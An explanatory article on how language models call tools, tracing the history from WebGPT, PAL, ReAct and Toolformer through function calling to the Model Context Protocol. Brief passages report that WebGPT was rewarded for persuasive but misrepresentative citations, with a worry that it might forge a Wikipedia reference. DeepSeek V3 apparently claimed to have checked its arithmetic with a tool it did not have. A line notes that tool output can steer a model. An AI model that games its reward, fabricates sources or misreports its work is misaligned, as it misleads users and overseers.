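# Tool use by large language models: working through web browsers, spreadsheets and design software

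## What a tool is and how a language model uses one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates which token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) is likely to come next in a passage, adds one, and repeats the process on the longer passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around such a model. Tool use means connecting a model to other programs, so that the text it produces can start a search, a calculation or a change to a file. Any program the model can call in this way is a tool, whether it is a calculator, a search engine, a spreadsheet or a 3D modelling package. Researchers began connecting models to tools in 2021. By 2026, coding assistants, research assistants and systems that operate a whole desktop used the same technique.

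*Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert's 2026 lecture on how developers train language models, gives two everyday requests that show why a model needs tools. The first is the question of who is president today. The model's training text ends at some date, so its answer may be outdated, but a single web search would settle it. The second is a request to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to a different folder and rename them by date. On its own, the model can describe the move well but can't carry it out, because another program has to move the files.

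### Arithmetic without a calculator

Calculation is a less clear-cut case, because models can do a good deal of it and keep improving. But a model without tools produces the digits of an answer the way it produces words, by predicting a likely continuation. If a long multiplication never appeared in its training text, the model can't recall the answer and has to work through a procedure, keeping track of partial results. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small experimental models, with two to twelve layers, that all got less than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right after standard training on the task.

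The errors can also be hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four, with no tools and almost no room for written working. The best model got 60.8% of them right. When another of the five, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer differed from the true product by only 1.1% on average, so a reader with only a rough estimate would not have noticed the error. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) found that somewhat older models read numbers off text, images and audio more than 99% correctly and still got the products wrong, so misreading the question does not explain such failures. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, and accuracy was often close to zero once that figure passed 100.

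The strongest models of late 2026 are far better than this. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems to solve without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every multiplication right, up to twenty digits by twenty, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five models with downloadable weights scored between 149 and 199. So it is no longer true in general that language models can't do arithmetic, and a leading model doesn't need a calculator to multiply five-digit numbers.

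A calculator still adds a guarantee. The wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished answers that looked just like the correct ones, and a good score on a sample of problems does not guarantee that the next answer will be right. Mohsenvand proves a version of this: when each step of a model's working can read the steps before it, no finite set of tests can certify that the working will stay correct on longer inputs. Longer sums also give a model more chances to go wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested leading models of 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits and found that many errors came from carrying a 1 wrongly in borderline columns, those that add up to 9 or 10. These errors were nearly independent of one another. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them avoids this kind of error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.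 A random 100-digit sum has about 19 such columns, so even a 1% error rate per column would make roughly one sum in six wrong.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a language model to multiply 48,217 by 3,906, and the model has a calculator available. The harness connects the model to the calculator. It is ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits.

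The harness starts by putting a description of the calculator into the model's context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once. The description gives the tool's name, an explanation in plain language and the format of its inputs. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "multiply",
  "description": "Multiplies two whole numbers. Returns the exact product.",
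  "inputs": { "a": "integer", "b": "integer" }
}
```

The model has only this description to go on and never receives the calculator's own code. The description also takes up space that the model could otherwise use for the task. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests offering fewer than about twenty tools at the start of a turn, partly because accuracy tends to be higher with a short list.

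The user's question comes next in the same text, and the model continues from there. Developers have trained it on many examples of tool use, so after a question like this one a likely continuation is a tool call, the structured text in which a model names a tool and gives its inputs:

```
{ "tool": "multiply", "a": 48217, "b": 3906 }
```

At this point no multiplication has taken place. The model has produced a line of text and stopped. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who use Claude, puts it. The harness recognises the line as a call, extracts the two numbers and passes them to the calculator, which computes the product and sends back a tool return:

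```
{ "result": 188335602 }
```

The harness adds the return to the text, usually with a label that links it to the call, and runs the model again. The context window now holds the description, the question, the call and the return, and the model continues with a sentence for the user, "48,217 times 3,906 is 188,335,602."

The figure is correct, since 48,217 times 3,900 is 188,046,300, 48,217 times 6 is 289,302, and the two add up to 188,335,602. The calculator did the multiplication, while the model picked a suitable tool, copied two numbers into the call and copied one number out of the return. Training reflects this division of work. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling*, developers typically train the model to predict the calls but not the text of the tool returns.

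This arrangement is vulnerable to copying errors. Suppose the model swaps two digits and writes 48271 in place of 48217. The calculator returns 188,546,526, which is the correct product of 48,271 and 3,906 but differs from the answer the user needs by about a tenth of one percent. No error message appears, because the calculator worked correctly. Many harnesses can force a call to match the declared format, which prevents some failures, such as a word where a number belongs, but not this one, because 48271 is also a valid integer.

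### From one call to an agent

Most tasks take more than one call. Anthropic's documentation describes a simple loop for handling them. The harness sends the model the conversation and the list of tools, runs any calls in the reply, appends the returns and sends everything back. The loop ends when a reply contains no calls, and the user gets the text of that reply. The loop takes about ten lines of code. An agent is a model in a harness that keeps making tool calls until the model judges the task finished.

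The same multiplication might be part of a small office job, in which a user asks an agent to fill in the total on an order sheet. The first call reads two cells and returns a quantity of 48,217 and a unit price of 3,906. The second call multiplies them. The third writes 188,335,602 into the total cell, and a careful agent makes a fourth call to read the cell back before it tells the user that the sheet is complete. Nobody has to program this sequence in advance. Each call depends on the text so far, including every earlier return, so the agent can adapt when a cell turns out to be empty or a file has a different name. This dependence also means that if the first step puts 48,271 into the text instead of 48,217, the multiplication, the entry in the sheet and the final message can all be wrong without any further mistake.

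Besides running the loop, an agent's harness includes what Lambert lists as the standing instructions to the model, the permissions that decide which files and programs the agent may access, and the management of the context window. The window has to be managed because tool results can be very long. A few web pages or a large table can fill it, and the harness then has to cut the text, summarise it or deliver it in portions, so the model may be working from less than the tool returned. A harness can also cap the number of rounds. Anthropic does this for tools that run on its own servers, such as web search. A task that reaches the cap comes back marked as paused, and the developer has to send it in again for the work to continue. The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, so an agent's test score reflects both the model and the harness.

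### Three routes into existing software

A calculator is easy to connect to a model because it takes in numbers and returns a number. A spreadsheet program or design package is harder because it has hundreds of commands and a screen made for people. A model can use such a program in three ways. First, the application's developer, or someone else, can offer functions that the model calls by name, such as one that reads a cell or one that adds a chart. A connector is a ready-made link that offers one application's functions to a model, and many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Second, the model can write a short program that drives the application or edits its files, and the harness runs that program. Lambert describes code execution as the most general tool, since one tool that runs code can replace many specialized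 ones. Third, in computer use, the model reads the screen from screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard actions as a person would. This works with any program that has a visible interface, including old ones that offer no functions and accept no code.

The routes differ in what they let the model see. A function returns only what its author chose to return. If the function that reads a cell gives only the value, the model cannot tell whether the cell holds a typed number or a formula, or whether a new chart is covering half the table. Code can read much more, including formulas, hidden rows and the full precision of every number, but only what the program is written to retrieve, and it normally reveals nothing about how the page looks. A screenshot shows the misplaced chart, but it also shows 0.33 where the cell contains 0.3333 and leaves out whatever is hidden or further down the sheet.

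An agent using a web browser can read the page's underlying structure, which contains the text and elements from which the browser draws the page, or look at a screenshot. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents, reports that reading the structure is quick but takes up a lot of the context window, while screenshots are slower but take up less. Anthropic found it more efficient to extract the text when summarising Wikipedia and to use screenshots when shopping for a laptop case on Amazon, where the full structure of a page is very long.

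### What the tool did, what it returned and what the user reads

When an agent reports that a job is complete, it bases that report on the text the tool returned about what it did. The tool's action, the returned text and the agent's report can each differ from the others.

A tool's return can indicate failure when the action succeeded, or success when it failed. For example, a payment may go through just before the connection drops, so the agent receives a timeout error and pays twice if it tries again. Or a shop's website may show a confirmation page although no order exists. WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use browsers, guards against false confirmations in tasks that change data by checking the records behind the website as well as the page. A wrong return is especially awkward when it carries no error message, which is called a silent error.

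The model's message can also differ from the return. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, and it usually added long numbers with a short program. It did much better than the models without code. Its remaining errors occurred when it failed to use the tool, or when the tool produced the right sum and the model copied it incorrectly. In the multiplication example, a copying error would be a return of 188,335,602 followed by a message giving 188,353,602. A message can also refer to a tool that doesn't exist. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of mental arithmetic by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had double-checked its results with a "reliable computational tool".

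Sorting out such cases requires ground truth, which means facts established independently of the model's report and used to judge the result. Anthropic treats the reservation database as the ground truth for an agent that books flights. The test is whether the database contains a booking, regardless of what the agent reports in its closing message. For the order sheet, the ground truth is the cell in the saved file, together with the quantity and price the user meant.

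That last part matters because a tool's action, its return and the model's message can all agree and still be wrong. With the swapped digits, the calculator multiplied 48,271 by 3,906 and returned their product, which the model reported accurately. Because the message matches the return, someone can find the error only by comparing the numbers in the call with those in the question.

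## 2021 to early 2023: models learn to search, browse and calculate

In 2021 the usual way to improve a language model's knowledge was to make it larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Google's PaLM reached 540 billion in 2022. Larger models recalled more facts. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3 with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA test. Without tools, GPT-3 gave the right answer within its first 20 words 65.9% of the time, and GPT-J 43.9%. It was reasonable to expect an even larger model to contain most of the facts people ask about.

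A larger model did no better on some other questions. GPT-3 correctly answered 0.8% of questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, and the smaller GPT-J answered 3.9%. The answers change every day, so a model can't learn them from old text.

Arithmetic was the other weak point. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) replaced one number in each of a set of school maths problems with a random number of up to seven digits. When it wrote out its working, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, solved 65.6% of the original problems and 23.1% of the altered ones. The researchers compared 25 pairs of answers, and in 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical in both versions, so the mistake was in the calculation. All these models are long obsolete, and their scores matter now mainly for comparing a model with a tool to the same model without one.

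### A browser made of text

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to look things up on the web. GPT-3 could only process text, so the OpenAI team built a text-only browser. At each step the model received a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of its past actions. It had to reply with one command, which could send a query to Microsoft's Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Any other reply had no effect but still counted towards the step limit, which was 100 in the main tests. The context window was cleared after every command, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps.

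The model collected evidence with the quote command. When it quoted a passage, the harness checked that the words appeared on the page and saved them with the page's title and web domain. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved passages and wrote its answer from them. For a question about why some words count as "bad", it collected passages from Vermont Public Radio and two other sites and wrote a paragraph with numbered citations. The check prevented invented quotations, but the model could still misread genuine ones, and Nakano and colleagues found that the remaining mistakes typically arose in paraphrasing or combining sources.

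Ordinary text doesn't contain the browser's commands, so contractors first demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions in a graphical version of the same browser, spending around 15 minutes on each. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict the commands the contractors had used.

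Imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond its teachers, so the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two answers to the same question and chose the better one. With most of these they trained a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer with its references and outputs a score. The scores are scaled so that they predict people's choices:

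```
probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
```

People should prefer A half the time if the scores are equal, about 73% of the time if A leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two.

To answer a new question, the best version of WebGPT made 64 separate attempts and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. Judges preferred the result to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time. Further training by reinforcement learning against the reward model helped less (58%) and added little when combined with the 64 attempts. Nakano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts, and the answer is chosen after it has seen what each site contains.

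### How good the answers were, and how good they looked

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers used new judges, gave them much shorter instructions, and removed WebGPT's citations so that the two kinds of answer would look more alike.

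The judges behind the 56% figure checked only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did no research of their own, because checking the facts independently would have been slow and subjective. The figure therefore shows that people found the answers useful and well supported, but not that they were true. Two judges gave the same verdict only about 73% of the time.

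Nakano and colleagues warned about this gap. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made its answers look more authoritative, and people tend to trust automated systems too readily. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. With a cautious prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of these questions. WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer and sometimes quoted very unreliable sites. Its answer to a question about whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success began with the claim that thought alone can make a wish come true.

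Training also gave WebGPT an incentive to pick persuasive passages, even where they misrepresented the evidence as a whole, because the reward model scored answers higher when their references convinced the judges. The researchers saw early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and they expected the problem to worsen as models became more capable. They had limited the browser to searches and existing links partly because a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reference that looked reliable.

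### Leaving the calculation to Python

Gao and colleagues handled arithmetic without any new training by using few-shot prompting, which places a few worked examples in the context window before the real question. Chain-of-thought prompting, the established version, used examples with the reasoning written in words. Gao and colleagues wrote the reasoning as a Python program and left out the answer, so that the model would also write a program, which the harness could run.

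One of their problems concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A program for it can be very short:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

Python gives 74. In the paper's example of reasoning in words, the model subtracted the six returned loaves instead of adding them and got 62. Python would not have corrected this mistake in the plan, just as the calculator did not correct the swapped digits, because an interpreter guarantees only that the calculation matches the program.

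That guarantee helped a lot when the numbers were large. On the original school problems, Codex scored 72.0% with Python and 65.6% with reasoning in words. On the problems with large numbers, it scored 61.2% with Python and 23.1% in words. To test whether writing code simply improved the model's reasoning, Gao and colleagues also had Codex write the program and then predict its output without running it. It scored 23.2% on the original problems, which shows that most of the benefit came from running the code.

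The method also helped outside arithmetic. For questions such as how many vegetables there are in a mixed list of furniture and food, the model wrote down only the vegetables and their quantities, and Python added them up. Accuracy on these questions rose from 73.0% to 96.7%. But the model had to be able to program, and an older one, text-davinci-001, did better when it reasoned in words than when it wrote code.

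In these experiments, the harness ran each program once, after the model had finished, and used the output as the answer without returning it to the model.

### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) put the tool's result back into the text and let the model continue from there. According to Lambert, researchers had until then treated reasoning and tool calls as separate subjects. In ReAct, the model alternates between the two. It writes a thought, which is a sentence or two of reasoning, then an action, which is a tool call. It then receives the result, called an observation, and writes another thought. A thought changes nothing outside the context window, but it shapes what the model writes next.

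The model could take three actions to answer factual questions. `search` returned the first five sentences of the named Wikipedia article, or a list of similar titles if no such article existed. `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submitted the answer. The trace below is shortened from an example that the researchers wrote by hand for the prompt. The task is to find the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into.

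| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation. | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | Mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| Nothing yet about an eastern sector. | `lookup[eastern sector]` | It reaches into the High Plains. |
| The elevation of the High Plains is still missing. | `search[High Plains]` | The name can mean either of two regions. |
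| The region in the United States is the right one. | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| This is the range in question. | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

At the third step the name turns out to be ambiguous, and the next search takes account of it.

The results on factual questions were mixed. Yao and colleagues used PaLM with between three and six such examples. On FEVER, a test of whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought reasoning without tools scored 56.3%. Actions without thoughts scored 58.9%, so access to Wikipedia accounted for part of the gain. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it found no answer in seven steps, taking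 a majority vote over many attempts to answer from the model's own knowledge.

To see why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA attempts. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with ReAct. In 47% of ReAct's failures the reasoning went wrong, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same thought and action. In 23% the search returned nothing useful, and the model then had difficulty recovering.

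ReAct's largest gains came in tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real products, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, while expert humans reached 59.6%.

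*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. It varied the examples in the prompt and found that neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts accounted for the performance. Performance depended instead on how closely the examples resembled the task, and changes as small as using synonyms could hurt it. This fits the original set-up, in which every ALFWorld prompt contained solved games of the same type as the one being tested. The criticism weakens the claim that written thoughts made PaLM a better planner, but it doesn't affect the simpler benefit of looking up a fact the model doesn't have.

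### Finding out which calls help

WebGPT depended on thousands of human demonstrations, while PAL and ReAct needed suitable examples in every prompt. *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) instead let the model produce its own training examples. It started from a few examples of tool use, had the model try tools on practice questions, added to the training set the attempts that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. On factual and mathematical questions, the resulting models clearly outperformed models of the same size without tools. However, the method needed questions with known answers and prepared a model for particular tasks.

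Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues published in February 2023, removed the need for known answers by using ordinary web text. Its idea is that a useful tool return should make the words that come next easier to predict. The procedure for GPT-J had four steps:

1. **Sample.** Shown a few examples of calls to a tool, the model proposes places in a text where a call might help and writes several possible calls for each.
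2. **Run.** The harness runs every proposed call and records the result.
3. **Filter.** A call stays only if its result makes the following text sufficiently easier to predict.
4. **Train.** The researchers insert the surviving calls and results into the original texts and train the model on them.

The filter uses the model's prediction loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually followed. Slightly simplified in notation, the rule is:

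```
keep the call if   L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺   = L(call with its result)
L⁻   = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)
L(z) = −[ w₀ ln p(x₀|z) + w₁ ln p(x₁|z) + w₂ ln p(x₂|z) + … ]
```

*x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are the tokens that follow the position of the call in the original text, and *p(xₖ|z)* is the probability that the model gives to token *xₖ*, given *z* and all the text before that token. *L(z)* is the loss when *z* is the extra text supplied, and *τ* is the threshold, normally 1.0 but 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. The weights *w₀*, *w₁* and so on are in the proportions 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first five tokens and zero after that. They add up to 1, so the first weight is one third. *L⁻* includes the call without its result because a question that names the topic may already make the next word likelier, and the result has to add something beyond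 that.

For example, a sentence might say that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, with a call to `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29". If the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 without the call's result, 0.29, and 0.80 with it, and the result doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens, the loss falls by ⅓ × (ln 0.80 − ln 0.02), or about 1.23. This is above the calculator's threshold of 0.5, so the call is kept. If the result had raised the probability only to 0.04, the loss would have fallen by 0.23 and the call would have been removed.

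The paper gives scores for individual calls. In a passage comparing temperatures of 735 and 499 kelvin, a call dividing one by the other scored 1.59, because the text went on to give the ratio. In a medical text with "85 patients (23%)", a call dividing 85 by 23 scored −0.02, because the result, though correct, had nothing to do with what followed. The filter also made mistakes. A search prompted by an advertising line about a "fast train to success" returned a passage about a song called "Fast Train" and scored 0.92, more than a good translation at 0.70. The formula does not test whether a result is true. If a web page contained a wrong percentage, the calculator's correct answer would make the page harder to predict, and the filter would tend to discard the call.

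### What Toolformer gained and what it could not do

After this training, GPT-J beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, at arithmetic. On ASDiv, a collection of maths word problems, it solved 40.4% with its tools and 14.8% when the researchers blocked its calls, while GPT-3 solved 14.0%. On the date questions it scored 27.3% to GPT-3's 0.8%. Learning to make the calls did not make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Size still mattered for broad factual knowledge, and on TriviaQA Toolformer scored 48.8% to GPT-3's 65.9%. Toolformer's search tool was simple, and the model could not improve a bad query. Across the model sizes tested, tools generally helped only from about 775 million parameters upward.

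Schick and colleagues list several limits of Toolformer. It couldn't use one tool's result as the input to another, because the procedure had sampled every call independently and the training texts contained no examples of this. A question about which club a footballer plays for now would ideally take two calls, one to the calendar and one to a question-answering tool with the date included. In the tests, the researchers also limited Toolformer to one call per question to stop it from calling tools endlessly. It was sensitive to the wording of a question and took no account of how much computation a call required. Without adjustment, it used tools too rarely. It made a call for only 8.5% of one set of factual questions, and the researchers had to lower the threshold for starting a call to get it to search every time. The filter was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator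 calls from more than a million documents.

### Tool use becomes a matter of training

By early 2023 there was good evidence that developers could train models to use tools much as they trained them to do other things. Some of the clearest came from the ReAct paper. Yao and colleagues compared four methods of prompting PaLM, and on the smaller versions, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct worked worst. After they trained these models on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, it worked best. The trained 62-billion-parameter model outperformed the 540-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods. Training on answers alone helped much less. The researchers thought this was because it teaches a model to memorise facts, which may be wrong, while ReAct training teaches it how to find them.

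The idea that a model should hold everything itself therefore lost ground. In February 2023, *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) surveyed work on reasoning and tools and gave such systems that name. It described them as a departure from pure language modelling, even though they still worked by predicting missing tokens. According to Lambert, every modern agent still alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The scale of training has grown enormously since then. WebGPT learned its commands from about 6,000 demonstrations. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, developers created some 51 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which the model could practise. Its scores and the number of steps it took per task both increased as training went on.

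Each early system also worked with only a few tools chosen by its builders and used its own format to call them. Outside developers had no standard way to add other tools until commercial function calling arrived later in 2023.

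## 2023 to 2025: from described functions to a shared connection standard

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI began letting other companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced the first twelve, from companies such as the travel site Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. To build a plugin, a company documented its API, the set of requests that its servers accept from other programs, and added a short file with two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model. When a user switched the plugin on, the harness copied the documentation into the context window. The model could then write requests to a service that had not been part of its training.

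OpenAI also ran two plugins of its own. One was a text browser, which could read web pages but not submit forms. The other, Code Interpreter, let the model run Python in a sandbox with no internet access. Its session lasted as long as the conversation, so later code could use earlier results. Users could upload a file and download the finished work.

OpenAI's own tools became popular faster than outside plugins. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison used browsing and Code Interpreter every day but had found no outside plugin worth keeping. He cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins did not yet have a proven market. People who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the plugin maker's own website. OpenAI closed the plugin system in 2024, but later systems kept the idea of describing a tool to a model at the moment of use.

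### Function calling

OpenAI released the more lasting version on 13 June 2023, announcing in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that developers could use the technique in their own software. A developer describes some functions, and the model either answers in words or returns the name of a function and the arguments to pass to it. Willison pointed out the same day that this is in effect the ReAct pattern, because the developer's code runs the function and gives the result back to the model.

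Developers had already done something similar with prompts alone. The essay *How LLMs are trained for function calling* describes natbot, which listed a few browser commands in plain English and relied on GPT-3 to use them. LangChain, a programming library, offered a general version of this in the month ChatGPT came out. OpenAI then standardised the format and trained its models to detect when a function was needed and to write arguments that matched the function's description.

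Google offered function calling with its Gemini models from December 2023, and Anthropic made tool use generally available for Claude in May 2024. The three interfaces worked alike but differed in detail. Lambert notes that they still label calls differently and that some models write calls as Python and others as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. A developer who had connected a database to one company's models therefore had to adapt the connection for another company's.

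### What a schema guarantees

Function descriptions use JSON Schema, a standard way to state what a piece of JSON must contain. One of OpenAI's examples was a function for questions such as "Who are my top ten customers this month?" A schema for it could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "get_customers_by_revenue",
  "description": "Lists the customers who spent most between two dates.",
  "parameters": {
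    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start_date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "end_date":   { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "limit":      { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date", "limit"]
  }
}
```

The types and the list of required fields are rules that software can check. The descriptions are advice to the model.

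Training makes a model likely to follow the rules, and constrained decoding makes it certain, provided the model gets to finish the call. Before the model adds each token, the software that runs it works out which tokens could still lead to a call that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest:

```
p′(x) = p(x) ÷ (total p of all permitted tokens)   if x is permitted
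p′(x) = 0                                          otherwise
```

Suppose the model is about to write the value of `limit` and gives a probability of 0.5 to `10`, 0.1 to `5` and 0.4 to a quotation mark, which would start a text value. The schema requires an integer, so the system sets the quotation mark's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.83 for `10` and 0.17 for `5`. The same method can restrict the function's name to those on the list. Lambert reports that production systems now enforce valid JSON this way, often under the name "strict mode".

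But `10` is still five times as likely as `5` after the adjustment. Constrained decoding removes malformed calls but doesn't help the model choose between well-formed ones. If someone asks in December 2026 about this month's best customers and the model fills in the dates for December 2025, the call is valid, the database runs it, and the user gets last year's list. A tighter schema can reject a date in the wrong format, but no general rule can determine which month the user meant.

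OpenAI's interface let developers require a model to call a particular function. If that function sends email and requires a recipient's address, but the conversation doesn't include one, the model has to put something in the field. Asking the user would be better, but the harness has to allow this.

### Invented functions and wrong arguments

In a 2023 project named Gorilla, researchers at Berkeley studied invented calls. They asked language models to write the line of code that would load a suitable machine-learning model from a public library for a given job. They counted a call as invented if it matched nothing in the documentation they had collected from these libraries. In one example, when asked for a speech-to-text system, GPT-4 named a model that didn't exist, and Claude picked the wrong library. Training a much smaller model on the documentation greatly reduced invented calls.

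Constrained decoding can now prevent this failure in ordinary function calls, where the list of names is short and known. It can still happen when a model writes free-form code, because the code may call a library function that doesn't exist, but this usually produces an error message that an agent can read and act on.

ToolLLM, also from 2023, covered more than 16,000 real APIs. That many descriptions would not fit in one prompt, so the system first retrieved a few that seemed relevant and then had the model plan a series of calls with them. Retrieval adds another way to fail, because the model may write a valid call to an unsuitable tool if the right one was not retrieved.

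The Berkeley group then built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) out of Gorilla's test. In its basic form, it checks that a call is valid JSON and that the tool name and arguments match the expected ones. A call that wrongly used last year's dates would pass a schema check but fail this test. Later versions added conversations that need several calls, and by late 2025 these made up 30% of the overall score, according to *How LLMs are trained for function calling*. That weighting affected the rankings. Salesforce's xLAM 2 models, which were trained on large numbers of simulated conversations, took the top two places on an earlier version, although they scored poorly in some other categories, including memory.

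By 2026 the leading laboratories were mostly reporting tests of whole tasks. The tool-use table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists four benchmarks, including MCP Atlas but not BFCL. MCP Atlas requires agents to find suitable tools on realistic servers, call them in sequence and combine the results into an answer. GPT-5.5 scored 75.3% on it, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2%, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. Tests of single calls are still useful for small models and for locating a fault, but a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent will finish a job.

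### One adapter for each side

When OpenAI launched plugins, it wrote that it expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to AI. The standard that emerged was Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released twenty months later. It replaced separately built connections with a common set of messages.

If *M* AI applications each need their own adapter for each of *N* tools, developers have to write *M* × *N* adapters. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of *M* + *N*. For 6 applications and 50 tools, that means 56 adapters instead of 300, and a seventh application adds one instead of 50. In practice, the reduction is less exact because products may support different versions or parts of the standard.

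In MCP, the host is the application a person uses, such as the Claude or ChatGPT app. A server is a program that offers some capability, such as access to a calendar or a company database. A client inside the host handles the connection to each server. A server can offer documents to read and ready-made prompts as well as tools.

To discover what a server can do, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name, description and input schema of each tool, and the host puts these into the model's context window. From there the process is ordinary function calling. When the model writes a call, the client passes it to the server as a `tools/call` request, here shortened from an example by the Model Context Protocol project (2026):

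```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "search", "arguments": { "q": "otters" } }
}
```

The server runs the search and sends back the result, which the host adds to the context window. MCP standardises the messages, but the quality of a description and the accuracy of a result still depend on whoever wrote the server. MCP also does not establish whether a server is trustworthy. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that text in a tool's output could direct a model to take unwanted actions, and a common standard makes it easier to add servers written by strangers.

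### From a desktop program to shared infrastructure

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the standard, explains that the standard's designers first had in mind a single application, such as Claude's desktop app, communicating with a server program on the same computer. That design was awkward for large online services, which spread their traffic over many machines. A client and a server opened a session by exchanging setup messages, and later requests depended on that session.

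The Model Context Protocol version of 28 July 2026 removed the session. Each request now carries the details needed to process it, so any machine running the server can answer. According to the specification's list of changes, when a service has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the server issues an identifier that the model includes as an ordinary argument in later calls. Keeping track of that information therefore depends on the model copying the identifier correctly.

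OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in spring 2025. That December, Anthropic handed the standard to the newly created Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation had 305 member organisations, including Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

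Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the official development kits a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure measures activity, not the number of users. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 2,500 contributors to the project by November. Neither number shows how many of the available servers work well, but MCP has clearly become the usual way to connect models to applications, including the design and engineering programs that gained connectors in 2025 and 2026.

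### When the tool list fills the window

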